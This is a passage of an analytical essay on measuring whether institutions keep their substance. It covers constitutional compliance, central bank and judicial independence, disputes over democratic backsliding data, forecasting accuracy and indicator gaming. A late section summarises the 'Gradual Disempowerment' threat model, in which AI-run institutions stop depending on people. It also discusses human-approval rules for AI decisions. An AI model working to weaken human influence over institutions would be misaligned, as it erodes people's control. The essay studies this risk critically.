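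Perhaps the most useful result is that governments comply more when the constitution allows the dismissal of a head of state or government who violates it. Requiring an oath to the constitution makes no significant difference. The comparison accounts for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide trends. But countries may add a dismissal clause just as they start taking the constitution seriously, and Gutmann and colleagues say the result needs a stronger test.

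The article describes version 2.0, which ends in 2020. It came out as a working paper in January 2023 and in a journal in 2024, with further updates planned. V-Dem publishes new ratings every year, so the delay could be shorter, but even a yearly update would have arrived after most of what Hungary's parliament did in the summer of 2010.

### Which written rights change practice

A gap measure shows whether governments keep a promise, but not whether writing it down made any difference. Chilton and Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, tested this for six political rights in 186 countries. They separated rights that people exercise through organisations, such as forming parties and unions, from rights that people exercise alone, such as free expression and free movement. They found that countries that wrote the organisational rights into their constitutions went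 on to respect them more, but found no such effect for the individual rights.

Their explanation is that a union or a party has members, money, lawyers and a strong interest in its own survival. If the government attacks it, it can organise a strike, go to court or campaign against the government at the next election. Someone whose letter a censor opens has the same legal right to complain but much less reason to expect it to work. The pattern also appears in the post-socialist countries of Europe and Asia, where freedom of assembly and association was the only written right associated with better practice on its own. Others seemed to help only under favourable conditions, such as independent courts or a strong civil society.

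The right not to be tortured is a good example of a right with nobody to defend it, because the victims are usually isolated and often unpopular. Good Authority's *The failure of constitutional torture prohibitions* suggests that bans on torture may fail because the state cannot enforce them, because the government never meant to honor them, or because much of the public supports torture when it fears terrorism.

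Countries may write down a right to unionise because they already have strong unions, in which case the text is a result of the practice rather than its cause. Chilton and Versteeg used several statistical methods to address this problem, but constitutions are not assigned at random, so some doubt remains. Petersen and Chatziathanasiou's review of the field, *Empirical research in comparative constitutional law* (2021), found that many studies are weak at establishing causes.

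If the finding is right, a form is more likely to keep its substance when some organisation would be harmed by its decay and can resist it. The organisation also has to be independent. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed the right to join trade unions, and tens of millions of workers did, but the party controlled the unions, which defended its production targets. So an observer should ask who would fight for a rule, whether they choose their own leaders, and whether the government has begun to weaken them. In 2023, a Hungarian law stripped the Medical Chamber of much of its power right after it had protested, a warning sign that was visible within a week.

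### Governors who lose their jobs

Many laws protect central banks from politicians, because a government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates and let inflation rise later. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the law in 72 countries on 16 points, such as who appoints the governor and how much the bank may lend to the government. They suspected that in many countries the law was a poor guide to the bank's actual independence, so they also counted how often the governor changed.

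One way to measure a central bank's independence in practice is to divide the number of changes of governor by the number of years. Between 1950 and 1989 this turnover rate ranged from 0.03 a year in Iceland, an average term of about 33 years, to 0.93 in Argentina, an average of about 13 months. Cukierman and his co-authors thought that a rate above roughly 0.2 to 0.25 suggested dependence, because a governor who serves no longer than a typical government has reason to please whichever one is in office. In industrial countries, stronger legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had no visible link to inflation, but high turnover went with high inflation.

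Low turnover is harder to interpret, because a central bank governor who does whatever the finance minister asks may keep the job for decades. Cukierman and Webb later proposed a narrower measure, the share of changes of government after which a new governor is appointed within six months. This measure is less likely to count a retirement as a political removal.

It is also unclear whether turnover among central bank governors causes inflation or results from it. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan used data on 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation makes a governor more likely to lose the job. Some governors are dismissed for doing the job badly, which is how accountability should work.

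The turnover rate of central bank governors does not record why they leave, as Turkey shows. In July 2019 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan removed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, before his term ended and complained that he had not followed instructions on interest rates, which the law still gave the bank the right to set. The turnover rate over the previous ten years rose from 0.2 to 0.3, as it would have if Çetinkaya had died. Erdoğan's stated reason was far more informative than the rate. By February 2024 the bank had changed governor four more times, and one governor had lost his job two days after a large interest rate rise.

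Data on governors' appointments and dismissals are about as cheap and quick to collect as political data can be, since governments announce them on the day. An average takes years to change, so for warning it makes more sense to record each early departure, what the governor had just decided, and what the successor did next.

### Judges

Feld and Voigt (2003) made a similar comparison for courts. Their index of legal independence measures the independence that the law gives a country's highest court. Their index of actual independence records, among other things, how long judges actually serve, how often governments remove them early, whether their pay and the court's budget keep up with prices, how often the number of judges changes, and whether other parts of the state carry out the court's rulings. Across 57 countries, economic growth was correlated with actual independence but not with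 legal independence.

Bernd Hayo and Stefan Voigt have tried to explain why courts' actual independence differs from the independence they have in law. In 2007 they concluded that legal guarantees do help to explain actual independence, but in the title of a 2018 paper they described the long-run relationship as "puzzling". Gutmann and Voigt (2020) found that European Union countries with the strongest formal guarantees tended to have courts that people saw as less independent. One possible reason is that countries write more protections where people trust judges less.

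Some guarantees may matter much more than others. In *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, Melton and Ginsburg (2014) found that only the rules on choosing and removing judges improved independence in practice, and that they did so when a constitution had both. This fits the result on dismissal clauses, because in both cases the provisions that seem to matter determine who can be removed from their job and by whom.

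The full index is slow to produce because researchers have to send questionnaires to experts in each country and wait for answers. Its components can be tracked faster. Hungary's early removals and forced retirements of judges were all in published laws, so anyone could have recorded them at the time. Some components need a closer look, since Magyar's government has also cut judges' terms short. Compliance with rulings is probably the hardest to explain away, because a government that carries out a judgment against it has accepted someone else's decision.

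### A rule that a human must decide

Laws and company policies increasingly require a person to make or approve certain decisions that an AI system prepares. All of these measures could be adapted to such rules. If an auditor checks only whether a person signed, compliance will be close to 100%, as it is for royal assent. The auditor would also need to check things the signature doesn't prove, such as whether the person saw the evidence and whether a refusal took effect.

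| Measure | Data it needs | When they arrive | Equivalent for a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham score | Texts, yearly practice ratings | A year or more later | Share of the decisions reserved for people that people really make, against a fixed list |
| Compliance database | Coded texts, V-Dem ratings | Two to three years later so far | A pass only if the person had time, evidence and the power to refuse |
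| Chilton–Versteeg test | Texts and practice before and after a rule | Many years later | Whether decisions stay with people more often where a union or professional body can enforce the rule |
| Governor turnover | Dates and reasons for departures | The same day, but years for a rate | Whether reviewers who refuse proposals keep their posts as long as those who approve |
| Judicial independence | Terms, removals, pay, budgets, obedience to rulings | Days to a year, but years for an index | Reviewers' numbers, pay and security, and how often a refused proposal goes ahead anyway |

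A weakened rule would be easy to miss, because changing a few words can turn "a person must decide" into "a person must be able to intervene". British data protection law used to forbid organisations to make significant decisions about people by purely automated means, with a few exceptions. In 2025 Parliament relaxed this, letting organisations automate many more of these decisions as long as people can contest them and ask for a human to step in. A lender whose automated refusals broke the old rule could therefore comply with the new one without changing anything, and the compliance rate would rise. There are still decent arguments for the change, and the safeguards may work well.

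People also exercise the new right alone. Someone refused a loan has to find out that a machine made the decision, think it worth objecting, and object without help. On Chilton and Versteeg's evidence, rights exercised alone are the least likely to change practice, and a body that could bring complaints on behalf of thousands of applicants would probably have more effect.

The largest difference between measuring this gap in firms and measuring it in central banks and courts may be access to data. A firm doesn't have to announce that it has moved a reviewer who kept rejecting the system's recommendations, as a government must when a governor or judge leaves, and the records that would reveal the move usually belong to the firm.

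## How reliable are the warnings that political scientists already have?

Political scientists are fairly good at picking out the countries most likely to lose their democratic institutions, but much worse at predicting when. They also disagree about whether democracy has declined worldwide since the early 2000s. Some trust facts that anyone can count, such as who won an election, while others trust expert judgement, and anyone choosing early warning signs faces the same choice.

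### Facts that anyone can count

The dispute filled a special issue of the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics* in 2024. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng defend the finding that started it, that electoral competition had not declined over the previous decade. The average country's expert ratings had fallen over the same period, both in V-Dem's data and in those of Freedom House, an American organisation that has rated countries' freedom since the 1970s.

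Little and Meng call a fact objective if several qualified people with the same information would record it the same way. The winner's share of the vote usually passes this test, but whether an election was "free and fair" does not. V-Dem's experts answer that question on a five-point scale, and on such questions an expert's rating typically differs from the average by 20% to 25% of the scale.

V-Dem corrects for experts who are always harsh or always lenient. It is much harder to correct for a whole profession that becomes harsher together, perhaps because newspapers write more about threats to democracy. Let $R$ be the average rating, $D$ the true level of democracy and $b$ the bias that all the experts share. Then

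$$\Delta R = \Delta D + \Delta b$$

where $\Delta$ means the change over time. A constant bias has no effect on the trend, but a growing pessimistic bias looks just like decline.

So Little and Meng collected facts instead. Ruling parties lost elections about as often in 2020 as in the late 1990s. Winners' average share of presidential votes and parliamentary seats had, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times, seriously tried to get around it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail had risen since about 2000, while murders of journalists had fallen since about 2008. Little and Meng combined twelve measures into an index, and its average in 2020 was close to its highest ever. When they weighted countries by population, the average fell from about 2018, mainly because of India and China.

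They reason that leaders silence newspapers and pack election commissions to stay in power, so if more leaders were doing this without being stopped, more of them should be winning elections. They accept that democracy has declined in some countries, including Hungary and Venezuela.

### What the counts leave out

Ten V-Dem researchers, including Knutsen and Marquardt, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They looked up individual countries in the index and found that China had a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Only four of the twelve measures had data for China, and it got full marks on all four. Its score dropped in 2018 because it abolished presidential term limits. Turkey scored highest in 1980, the year the army seized power.

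Gaps in the data also probably make the world trend based on the remaining facts look too stable, because facts tend to be missing for country-years in which V-Dem's ratings fell. Even simple facts need some judgement. In one of the main election datasets that Little and Meng used, two people coding the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, and only 58% on some questions.

Freedom House objected to the choice of facts. A low count of attacks on journalists can mean that the press is safe or that hardly any of it is left to attack. Independent Russian media now exist only abroad, but Gorokhovskaia notes in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that Russia had 31 murders of journalists before 2010 and six afterwards, which taken alone would suggest that its press had become freer. Nicaragua had two murders of journalists in about thirty years and two journalists in prison, but in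 2021 alone its government oversaw the closure of 20 independent news outlets and seized newspapers' ink and paper.

The two sides disagree less about elections than they seem to. Freedom House's average scores for the electoral process stayed roughly level after 2005, rising slightly for a time, while its scores for freedom of expression, the rule of law, and the freedom to organise fell. V-Dem's ratings show a similar pattern. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a country becomes less democratic when its government censors the press but can still lose an election.

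Freedom House also described how it keeps mood from influencing its scores. An analyst can change a score only after something has happened, and only with evidence of its effect. Proposed laws don't count. This rule is sensible for a rating, but it necessarily makes the rating late. A bill to take over a court wouldn't change the score until it had passed and somebody had felt the consequences.

### Did the experts become stricter?

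Knutsen and colleagues tested for what they call "bad-vibes bias". If experts everywhere had become gloomier, they reasoned, ratings should have slipped almost everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022 the electoral democracy score fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11, and did neither in more than 100. They also checked whether experts had lowered their old ratings, which V-Dem allows. Fewer than 1.4% had changed any score since 2019, and those who had were not consistently harsher.

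These tests make a large bias less likely, but neither rules it out. Experts might be gloomiest about the countries most often in the news, which would lower scores in some places and not others. An expert who has become stricter may also apply the new standard to this year's ratings without revising the old ones, which would create a false decline. Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that V-Dem's statistical model probably could not correct the scores if all the experts on a country became stricter at once.

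A more direct check is to estimate how the experts of the 1990s would have judged the facts of the 2010s. Weitzel, Gerring and two colleagues did roughly this in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, although two of the four had also signed V-Dem's reply. They trained a random forest, a statistical method that averages many decision trees, to predict each organisation's ratings from 26 observable facts, such as parties' vote shares and changes of government. They trained it only on years before 2000 and then used it to predict the ratings up to 2022, so any change in experts' standards after 2000 would not affect the predictions.

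| World average, 0 to 1 | 2005 | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem electoral score | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.521 | 0.494 |
| Predicted from facts | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.542 |
| Freedom House score | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.526 |
| Predicted from facts | 0.607 | 0.633 | 0.652 | 0.641 |

V-Dem's scores stay close to the predictions until about 2015 and differ from them by only 0.048 in 2022. Freedom House's gap is more than twice as large and starts around 2006, when the organization reworded several questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23, and later to 128. Its current ratings may well be better than its old ones, but that makes comparing the two a poor way to measure change. The predictions fall slightly after 2018, by less than their margin of error, and Weitzel and colleagues think "stasis" describes the world better than backsliding.

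The results for single countries are more useful for early warning. The model predicted clearly higher democracy scores than V-Dem's experts gave Hungary, India and Turkey, among others. Even the sceptics Little and Meng accept that Hungary declined, so the facts missed something in at least one case. Weitzel and colleagues also expect the model to register changes late, because most of their facts come from elections. If a government shuts the main opposition newspaper and wins more votes as a result, the model will register the effect only at the next election.

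### Counting events instead

Another approach is to record what governments do, event by event. Baron, Blair and Gottlieb, in *An Events-Based Approach to Understanding Democratic Erosion*, describe a dataset that began in university courses. Students at more than 70 universities write standard case histories, and coders turn them into dated events of three kinds: precursors, such as attacks on judges' legitimacy; symptoms, such as a real loss of judicial independence; and resistance, such as a court ruling against the executive.

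Turkey shows why counts and ratings can disagree so much. Seven of the twelve measures in Little and Meng's index did not change there between 2000 and 2020, and neither did six of Weitzel and colleagues' 26 facts, so none of these could have warned anyone of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's rise to dominance over those two decades. In *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025), Baron, Blair and colleagues use Turkey and Brazil to argue that data on events can help reconcile the other measures.

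Events seem the most promising basis for early warning because they have dates and leave a record that others can check. But the dataset is not yet a warning system. The number of events peaks in 2018, but coverage is also most complete for recent years, so some of the rise may reflect better record-keeping. Students also write about countries where erosion is already plausible, so the data are less likely to include attacks on judges in countries where nothing followed. Without those cases, nobody can work out how often a "precursor" is a false alarm.

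### Why are leaders not staying longer?

In their rejoinder, Little and Meng pointed out that nobody had disputed their main finding about elections. They said they had built the index to summarise world trends and had warned readers not to use it to score single countries. They welcomed the tests for bias but noted that none directly checked for bias that grows over time. They also thought the field was accepting weaker evidence than usual, since Weitzel and colleagues had described a change smaller than their own margin of error as evidence of backsliding.

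Their best question was why, if leaders have weakened people's rights, those leaders are not staying in power longer. They offered two possible answers. Attempts to weaken democracy may be no more common than before, or they may be more common but fail because voters punish them.

They calculate in a footnote that if experts wrongly marked down ten countries by a fifth of the scale, the average for 200 countries would fall by only 0.01. Real declines of the same size in ten countries would lower it just as little, so the world average is a poor early warning whichever side is right about the trend.

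### The latest ratings, and language models as raters

V-Dem's newest figures are bleaker. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) find in *Democracy Report 2026* that democracy is declining in 44 countries and growing in 18. They count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, though borderline cases mean the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. The average country's liberal democracy score is 10% below its 2012 peak and back to its 1995 level. The report's more dramatic headline figure, a return to the 1978 level, comes from weighting countries by population.

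The fall in the average country's score has been statistically significant since 2020, which partly addresses Little and Meng's complaint about weak evidence. But V-Dem's margin of error reflects how much experts disagree, so it would not reveal a bias they all share.

According to Nord and colleagues, freedom of expression is often the first thing to decline. It had declined in 44 countries over ten years, while the quality of elections had declined in 22. In the United States, the freedom of expression score dropped from 0.94 to 0.73 between 2023 and 2025, while the electoral scores stayed stable. If that order is typical, restrictions on speech are an early warning sign. But questions about speech also leave experts the most room for judgement, so if experts were becoming stricter, those scores would probably fall first too. Counts of closed outlets, refused licences and prosecutions would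 help to show whether speech is declining first or experts are becoming stricter, provided they were collected in every country rather than only the worrying ones.

*Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) examined whether AI systems could replace the experts, by giving two language models the same 54 questions that V-Dem had asked its experts about 171 countries in 2023. Within a country, both models tended to give their higher and lower marks on the same questions as the experts did, but the marks were often too low or too high. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave lower marks than the experts in about 80% of countries, by 0.28 points on average, and Meta's Llama-3.1 gave higher marks in 97%, by 0.5 points. Most questions had four- or five-point scales. The models differed most from the experts on the countries where help was most needed, those on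 which the experts also disagreed with one another.

Averaging the two models cut the difference to about 0.1, but only because one model's ratings happened to be too pessimistic and the other's too optimistic. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. But switching to a new model can suddenly change the shared bias, which would still be a problem for anyone tracking change. It would be safer to have the new model rate all the past years again before comparing this year with last.

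### How long elections keep their force

*When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, by Hern and Jacob, partly answers Little and Meng's question about voters. It covers 105 elections in 63 countries between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader or ruling party sought re-election while democracy was eroding. The incumbents lost 30 of these elections. They lost 22 of 54 (41%) in countries that still counted as democracies and 8 of 51 (16%) in autocracies.

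Incumbents of all kinds lost about a third of elections in the 2000s, so leaders who erode a democracy seem to lose at least as often as others while the country is still a democracy. This fits the idea that many attempts to erode democracy backfire, and it helps explain how rights could decline without incumbents winning more often. The comparison is rough because the two groups of elections cover different countries and years.

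Becoming an autocracy also probably doesn't account for the whole drop from 41% to 16%, because the leaders who get that far were likely stronger to begin with. Even then, governments can lose power. V-Dem still classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, and its voters removed the government four months later.

The visibility of repression appears to matter a good deal in elections. Hern and Jacob found that incumbents lost more often after highly visible repression, such as jailing opponents or closing media outlets, and that this link was strongest in democracies. They found no such link between defeat and the number of institutions under attack. Hern (2025), in *Visibility of autocratization and election outcomes*, had already argued that studies of voters needed to take visibility into account. Leaders may instead turn to open repression when they already expect to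 lose, in which case the repression would be a sign of weakness and not the cause of the defeat.

Either way, voters do not give reliable warning of packed courts and rewritten procedures. Someone has to notice those steps and explain them before the election, while the 41% figure still applies.

### What forecasters have achieved

V-Dem's *V-Forecast* estimates the risk that a country will fall to a lower regime category, for instance from democracy to autocracy. It averages three statistical models and uses more than 7,000 country-years of data. V-Dem tested it on forecasts for 2010 to 2019 and reported two scores.

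The score of 0.85 means that, given one case in which a country fell and one in which a country did not, the model assigns the first a higher risk 85% of the time. The score of 0.45, which is closer to what users of warnings need, is roughly the share of warnings that turn out right, averaged over every alarm setting from very strict to very sensitive. Random guessing would score about the yearly rate of such falls, which ranged from 1.4% to 10%. So the model is far better than chance, but on average more than half its warnings would be wrong.

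The model also predicts V-Dem's own ratings, so any bias in them carries over into its forecasts. V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year and corrects old scores. A fair test would use the scores as they stood at the time of the forecast, since a forecaster in 2012 could not have known about a correction made in 2020.

Much of the risk that such models identify is long-lasting. Goldstone and colleagues (2010), working for a research group funded by the American government, built a model that distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable, two years ahead and with over 80% accuracy. It used only a few variables, above all the type of regime, along with infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and discrimination by the state. Because these change slowly, a country that the model identifies as worth watching may stay on the list for twenty years.

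Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compared expert forecasts of 69 possible bad events with what happened. It had collected about 254 forecasts per event on average. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* reports that the experts overestimated the likelihood of such events, but that their forecasts were very accurate once the group had pooled them and adjusted for pessimism. This gives some support to Little and Meng's suspicion, though experts who overestimate future dangers may still judge the present correctly.

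Forecasters can also be too optimistic. In 2007 an analyst at the US National Intelligence Council and a colleague used projections of countries' age structures to forecast the rise and fall of liberal democracy from 2010 to 2020. Cincotta (2021), in *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy*, judged that the forecasts had done surprisingly well overall but predicted too much liberalisation. A correction for pessimism that improved one decade's forecasts could easily make the next decade's worse.

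### Slower recovery as a warning

Some researchers hope for a warning that would work without anyone knowing the cause of the trouble. In theory, a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks, because the forces that normally pull it back have weakened. Scientists call this critical slowing down. In the simplest model, $x_t$ is the distance from normal in year $t$:

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

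Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random shock and $\varphi$, between 0 and 1, is the share of last year's disturbance that remains. A shock shrinks to less than a tenth of its size in four years when $\varphi$ is 0.5, and in 22 years when $\varphi$ is 0.9. The swings also get larger as $\varphi$ rises. The variance of $x$ is $\sigma^2/(1-\varphi^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shocks, so it increases from $1.33\sigma^2$ to $5.26\sigma^2$ as $\varphi$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9. An observer would therefore look for larger swings and for years that increasingly resemble the year before.

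This has worked in nature. Carpenter and colleagues (2011) slowly added predatory fish to a lake and saw the signs more than a year before its food web finished changing. The evidence from human societies is thinner and comes mostly from the distant past. Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) used radiocarbon dates to estimate population in Neolithic Europe and found similar signs before collapses. Scheffer and colleagues (2021) found them in the pace of building before several upheavals among the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest. In modern stock markets, Guttal and colleagues (2016) found larger price swings before crashes but no slowing in recovery from disturbances.

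Nobody seems to have shown critical slowing down before the decline of a modern parliament or democracy. One obstacle is that data are scarce. With 20 yearly observations and a true $\varphi$ of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.19, so a rise to 0.7 could easily be chance. Expert ratings add to the problem because an expert who sees no news is likely to repeat last year's score, and a run of repeated scores looks like slow recovery.

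Picking cases after the fact can also mislead, as it did with the Roman and Abbasid courts. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that could collapse by chance, with no tipping point approaching. Among those that collapsed, the warning signs appeared far too often. There may also be no tipping point to detect, because an institution that gradually loses its functions, with nothing to restore them, could decline all the way without one.

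### One warning in five

Most warnings about modern countries are likely to be false alarms, for the same reason as with the royal courts. Suppose that 3% of 170 countries, or about five, start to lose their democratic institutions in any year, and that a warning system catches 80% of these but also raises an alarm in 10% of the other countries. It would give about 4 true warnings and 16 false ones, so only one warning in five would be right. For half the warnings to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 2.5%.

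A second check helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If researchers applied a different test with the same accuracy to only the 20 countries with a warning, it would confirm about 3 of the true warnings and fewer than 2 of the false ones, so about two-thirds of the confirmed warnings would be right. However, the two tests together would catch only 64% of the real cases. Two measures that draw on the same experts or newspapers are not independent.

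Whether one in five is good enough for a warning depends on the action it prompts. That rate easily justifies sending two researchers to read a country's new laws, but it is far too low to justify imposing sanctions.

### Losses without a date

That calculation assumed that a country either starts to lose its institutions in a given year or does not. This assumption is reasonable for a coup. When the loss is gradual, somebody has to choose the starting date, and whether a warning counts as right depends on that date.

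Hungary's record would support dating the loss to 2010, when a new majority changed how judges were chosen, or to 2018, when outside ratings fell. Suppose a warning came in 2009, and the rules count it as correct if the loss begins within two years. It would be a success under the first date and a false alarm under the second.

Slow losses also take a long time to reach any fixed threshold. Nord and colleagues count a part of democracy as declining when its score is at least 0.05 lower than ten years earlier and the margins of error do not overlap. A score that slips by 0.01 a year needs at least five years to qualify, and no single year's drop would look unusual. Knutsen and colleagues found the same pattern in V-Dem's data, where a world trend is clear in ten-year changes but hardly visible in one-year changes. Measuring over a longer period makes a slow loss easier to see but leaves less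 time to respond.

Some warnings can't be scored yet. If a country's institutions have lost a little of their substance and then stopped declining, the rest of the loss may come later or never, so a forecaster who always predicts decline can keep claiming to be early.

### When officials know the test

An indicator can also stop working because people have started to use it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments rely on them for control, an idea now generalized as Goodhart's law. A warning sign is useful because it usually appears when an institution is losing its substance. If a bad score would lose officials money or damage their reputation, they have a reason to remove the sign while they continue to weaken the institution.

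Knutsen and colleagues give the example of a test for election fraud that looks for odd patterns of digits in official results, because people who invent vote totals tend to overuse certain digits. Once the method is public, dishonest officials can randomise the digits. The test then finds fewer frauds, and elections seem to have become cleaner. In Hungary, the government met its target for public consultation but set very short deadlines, so the figure stayed good even though consultation itself got worse.

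In the earlier example, if officials learn to hide the sign in half the cases that the system used to catch, the system gives about 2 true warnings a year instead of 4. It still gives 16 false ones, because governments with nothing to hide have not changed their behaviour. Only one warning in nine is now right, but a casual reader would take the fall in the total number of warnings as good news.

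Raters can also come under pressure. In 2021 the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries' business regulations, after an outside inquiry concluded that staff had changed China's data under pressure from the bank's leadership. The ranking had been worth publishing partly because governments had cared about it for years.

Indicators are harder to game when a government would have to give up something real to fake them. A ruling party can't pretend to lose an election without leaving office, which is a strong argument for Little and Meng's favourite measure. But an election result is a late sign, and early ones, such as pressure on editors, are easier to hide. Keeping part of the test secret or changing it from year to year, as examiners do with their questions, can protect the early signs from gaming. That makes results harder to compare over time, so a sensible compromise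 would be to publish a fixed set of measures and occasionally check them against others that officials have not seen.

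## Do governments and markets still answer to people they no longer depend on?

Every ruler discussed so far needed large numbers of people. Augustus needed soldiers, Stalin needed workers, and Orbán's government needed taxpayers. AI could make governments and companies need people much less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could then lose their influence over both, even if they kept every vote they have now.

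### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well now, but that nothing guarantees this. Markets have traded in slaves, and governments have murdered their own citizens.

Their second premise is that people influence these systems in two ways. People steer them on purpose, by voting, choosing what to buy, striking or boycotting. People also have influence because the systems need them. Cafés sell coffee to people who have money to spend, and most people have money because they do useful work. A government that relies on taxes benefits from healthy, educated taxpayers, and it cannot give its police and soldiers orders that too many of them would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have always had it.

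The third premise is that AI could take over people's work, so institutions would no longer need them. People would also find it harder to steer institutions deliberately. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers, and a boycott achieves little if the boycotters have hardly any money. Citizens don't have to be useful to vote, but politicians might rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. A government that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation would also risk less by taking away their rights.

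Fourth, systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. Fifth, trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when tobacco companies used their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. The sixth claim is that all this could leave people permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens. In the milder version, people are rich but no longer direct the economy. In the worse one, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

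All of this could happen without any AI system wanting power. Companies that insist on human checks may lose business to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.

Most of the argument depends on the third premise, and history gives a reason to qualify it. American planters depended entirely on the people they enslaved, who had almost no say in anything. When the Soviet government badly needed workers in 1940, it made leaving a job a crime. Being needed seems to give people influence only if they can withhold what the other side needs. The step from less influence to a permanent loss of it has the least support, because no society has gone through it.

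### What they would measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each system, some of which have existed for decades.

| System | Proposed measure | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | Official figures for most rich countries |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No official series |
| Economy | Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | Surveys of AI use, which rarely ask who decides |
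| Economy | Spending by AI systems without supervision | Private payment records at best |
| Economy | Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Industry accounts and share prices, with no agreed dividing line |
| Culture | Share of popular content that people made | Occasional studies, using detectors that make mistakes |
| Culture | How common and how deep relationships with AI are | Surveys and AI companies' own studies |
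| Culture | AI's ability to persuade and to move people emotionally | Experiments with differing methods |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Counts of length and cross-references |
| Politics | AI's role in courts, policy and security | Partial government lists, weakest on security |
| Politics | Whether democratic procedures change outcomes | Academic studies of a few countries, usually years late |

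AI's share of GDP would be hard to measure even with perfect records. National accounts divide income by who gets paid, and the income from an AI system's work goes to its owner, so it counts as profit. If a lawyer and an AI system write a contract together, there is no obvious way to divide the fee between their contributions.

Complex legislation is also an ambiguous sign. Laws were getting longer well before AI could draft them, and AI might help ordinary people understand long laws.

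### States that live on oil

No government yet relies mainly on taxes from AI companies, but several rely mainly on oil revenue. Political scientists call these countries rentier states because much of their revenue is rent from abroad that few of their people help to earn. If needing people is the main reason governments answer to them, rentier states should be less democratic than other countries.

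Ross (2001) tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with its oil exports, as a share of GDP, five years earlier. He allowed for income, past democracy, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 46% of GDP in 1995, the oil alone lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect. Food exports were associated with slightly more democracy, which fits the premise, because farming needs far more workers than oil production.

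The damage was greater in poor countries. In Ross's model, a find worth $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people lowers the score by 0.93 points if income per head starts at $800, and by 0.16 if it starts at $8,000.

Ross then tested possible reasons for oil's effect on democracy. He measured the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, incomes, profits and capital gains. An extra 10 percentage points was associated with a democracy score 0.2 points higher, and including this measure reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Including government spending reduced it by 7%, and military spending by 6%. These results are consistent with rulers using oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression, but most of oil's effect remains unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy disappeared when Ross used taxes from two or three years earlier instead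 of one.

His measure counts taxes on company profits together with taxes on wages. A government funded by taxing AI companies would therefore score as high as one funded by taxing workers, so even a strong link between taxation and democracy would not show whether it matters who pays.

More seriously, Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he used country fixed effects, which in practice compare each country with itself over time. Oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic for some other long-standing reason.

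### The long-run challenge and the reply

In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built on earlier doubts that oil and mineral wealth weakens democracy, using data going back to 1800. In the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined, resource wealth and democracy moved in opposite directions in 8 and in the same direction in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. In a fixed-effects model of 163 countries, higher oil income went with slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

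Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that data from most of those two centuries could not reveal an effect. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year. Foreign companies then kept most of the profit until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

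From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often, or about five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted as producers only countries with at least $500 of oil per person. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country comparison had no control group. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more.

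The size of the effect depends on the year assumed for the break. About $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowers a country's score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break is set in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is set in 1984. Andersen and Ross think nationalisation explains the change but say they cannot prove it.

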